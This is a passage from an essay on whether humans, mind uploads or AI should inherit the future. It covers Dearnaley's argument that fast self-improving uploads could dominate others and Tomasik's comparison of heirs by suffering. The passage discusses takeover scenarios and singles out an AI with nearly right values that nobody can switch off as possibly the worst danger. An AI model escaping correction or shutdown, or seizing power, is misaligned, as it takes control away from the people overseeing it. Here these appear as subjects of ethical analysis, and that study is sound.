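Humans have some advantages as heirs. We know roughly what they want. Even Davidson grants that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, and a future with plenty of those would be worth something by almost anyone's standards. Humans also already have sympathy, though it is unreliable, and Dietrich's machines would need to acquire it.

People have also widened the circle of those they care about. Dietrich's own examples include laws against slavery and discrimination, and the protection of nature. Progress has been slow and sometimes reversed, and people made it by arguing with one another and changing their minds. A faithful upload would keep that ability as long as it had others to argue with.

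Institutions such as elections, courts and the separation of powers do much to keep bad people from gaining power, or to limit what they can do with it. Althaus and Baumann think many of the best political safeguards against cruel leaders are probably already in use. But most of these safeguards rely on rulers being mortal and not much cleverer than the people who restrain them. Anyone defending uploads as heirs would have to show that similar safeguards could restrain an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a judge.

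Dearnaley, a writer on AI and ethics, argues that uploads are no more aligned with one another than people are, so they would compete, and whoever improved himself fastest could dominate both the other uploads and biological people. He proposes that all the copies of one person share a single vote, which would at least stop anyone from winning an election by duplicating himself. He would also make uploads who want extra abilities give something up in return, such as the privacy of their thoughts. But he thinks that only a trustworthy AI, smarter than the smartest upload, could enforce such rules. If he is right, people can't use uploading to avoid the problem of making AI safe, because they would have to solve that problem first.

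### Suffering under almost-human minds

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik compares the possible heirs by how much suffering they would lead to, rather than by how well they would behave. He doesn't simply favour the one most like us. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would be very bad for the people in its way. Afterwards, though, its factories might contain few minds capable of suffering, because repetitive work needs little intelligence. A future that humans controlled would probably be far more varied, and would therefore contain far more minds that can feel. Tomasik hopes that few of them would suffer badly, but doesn't take it for granted.

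Tomasik thinks the greatest danger may be an AI with almost the right values that nobody can switch off, because it might fill its world with minds like ours and get their lives horribly wrong. A paperclip-making AI would hardly ever create human-like minds by accident, since its goals have nothing to do with them. If humans kept control of an AI, they would probably notice mistakes and fix them. Tomasik says his analysis is very uncertain.

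A faithful copy of Ruth would not be a near miss of this kind, because it would know from experience what makes a human life go badly. An edited copy might be, for example if the engineers removed her anger and damaged her ability to recognise distress. She could then go on creating people out of affection without noticing that they were miserable.
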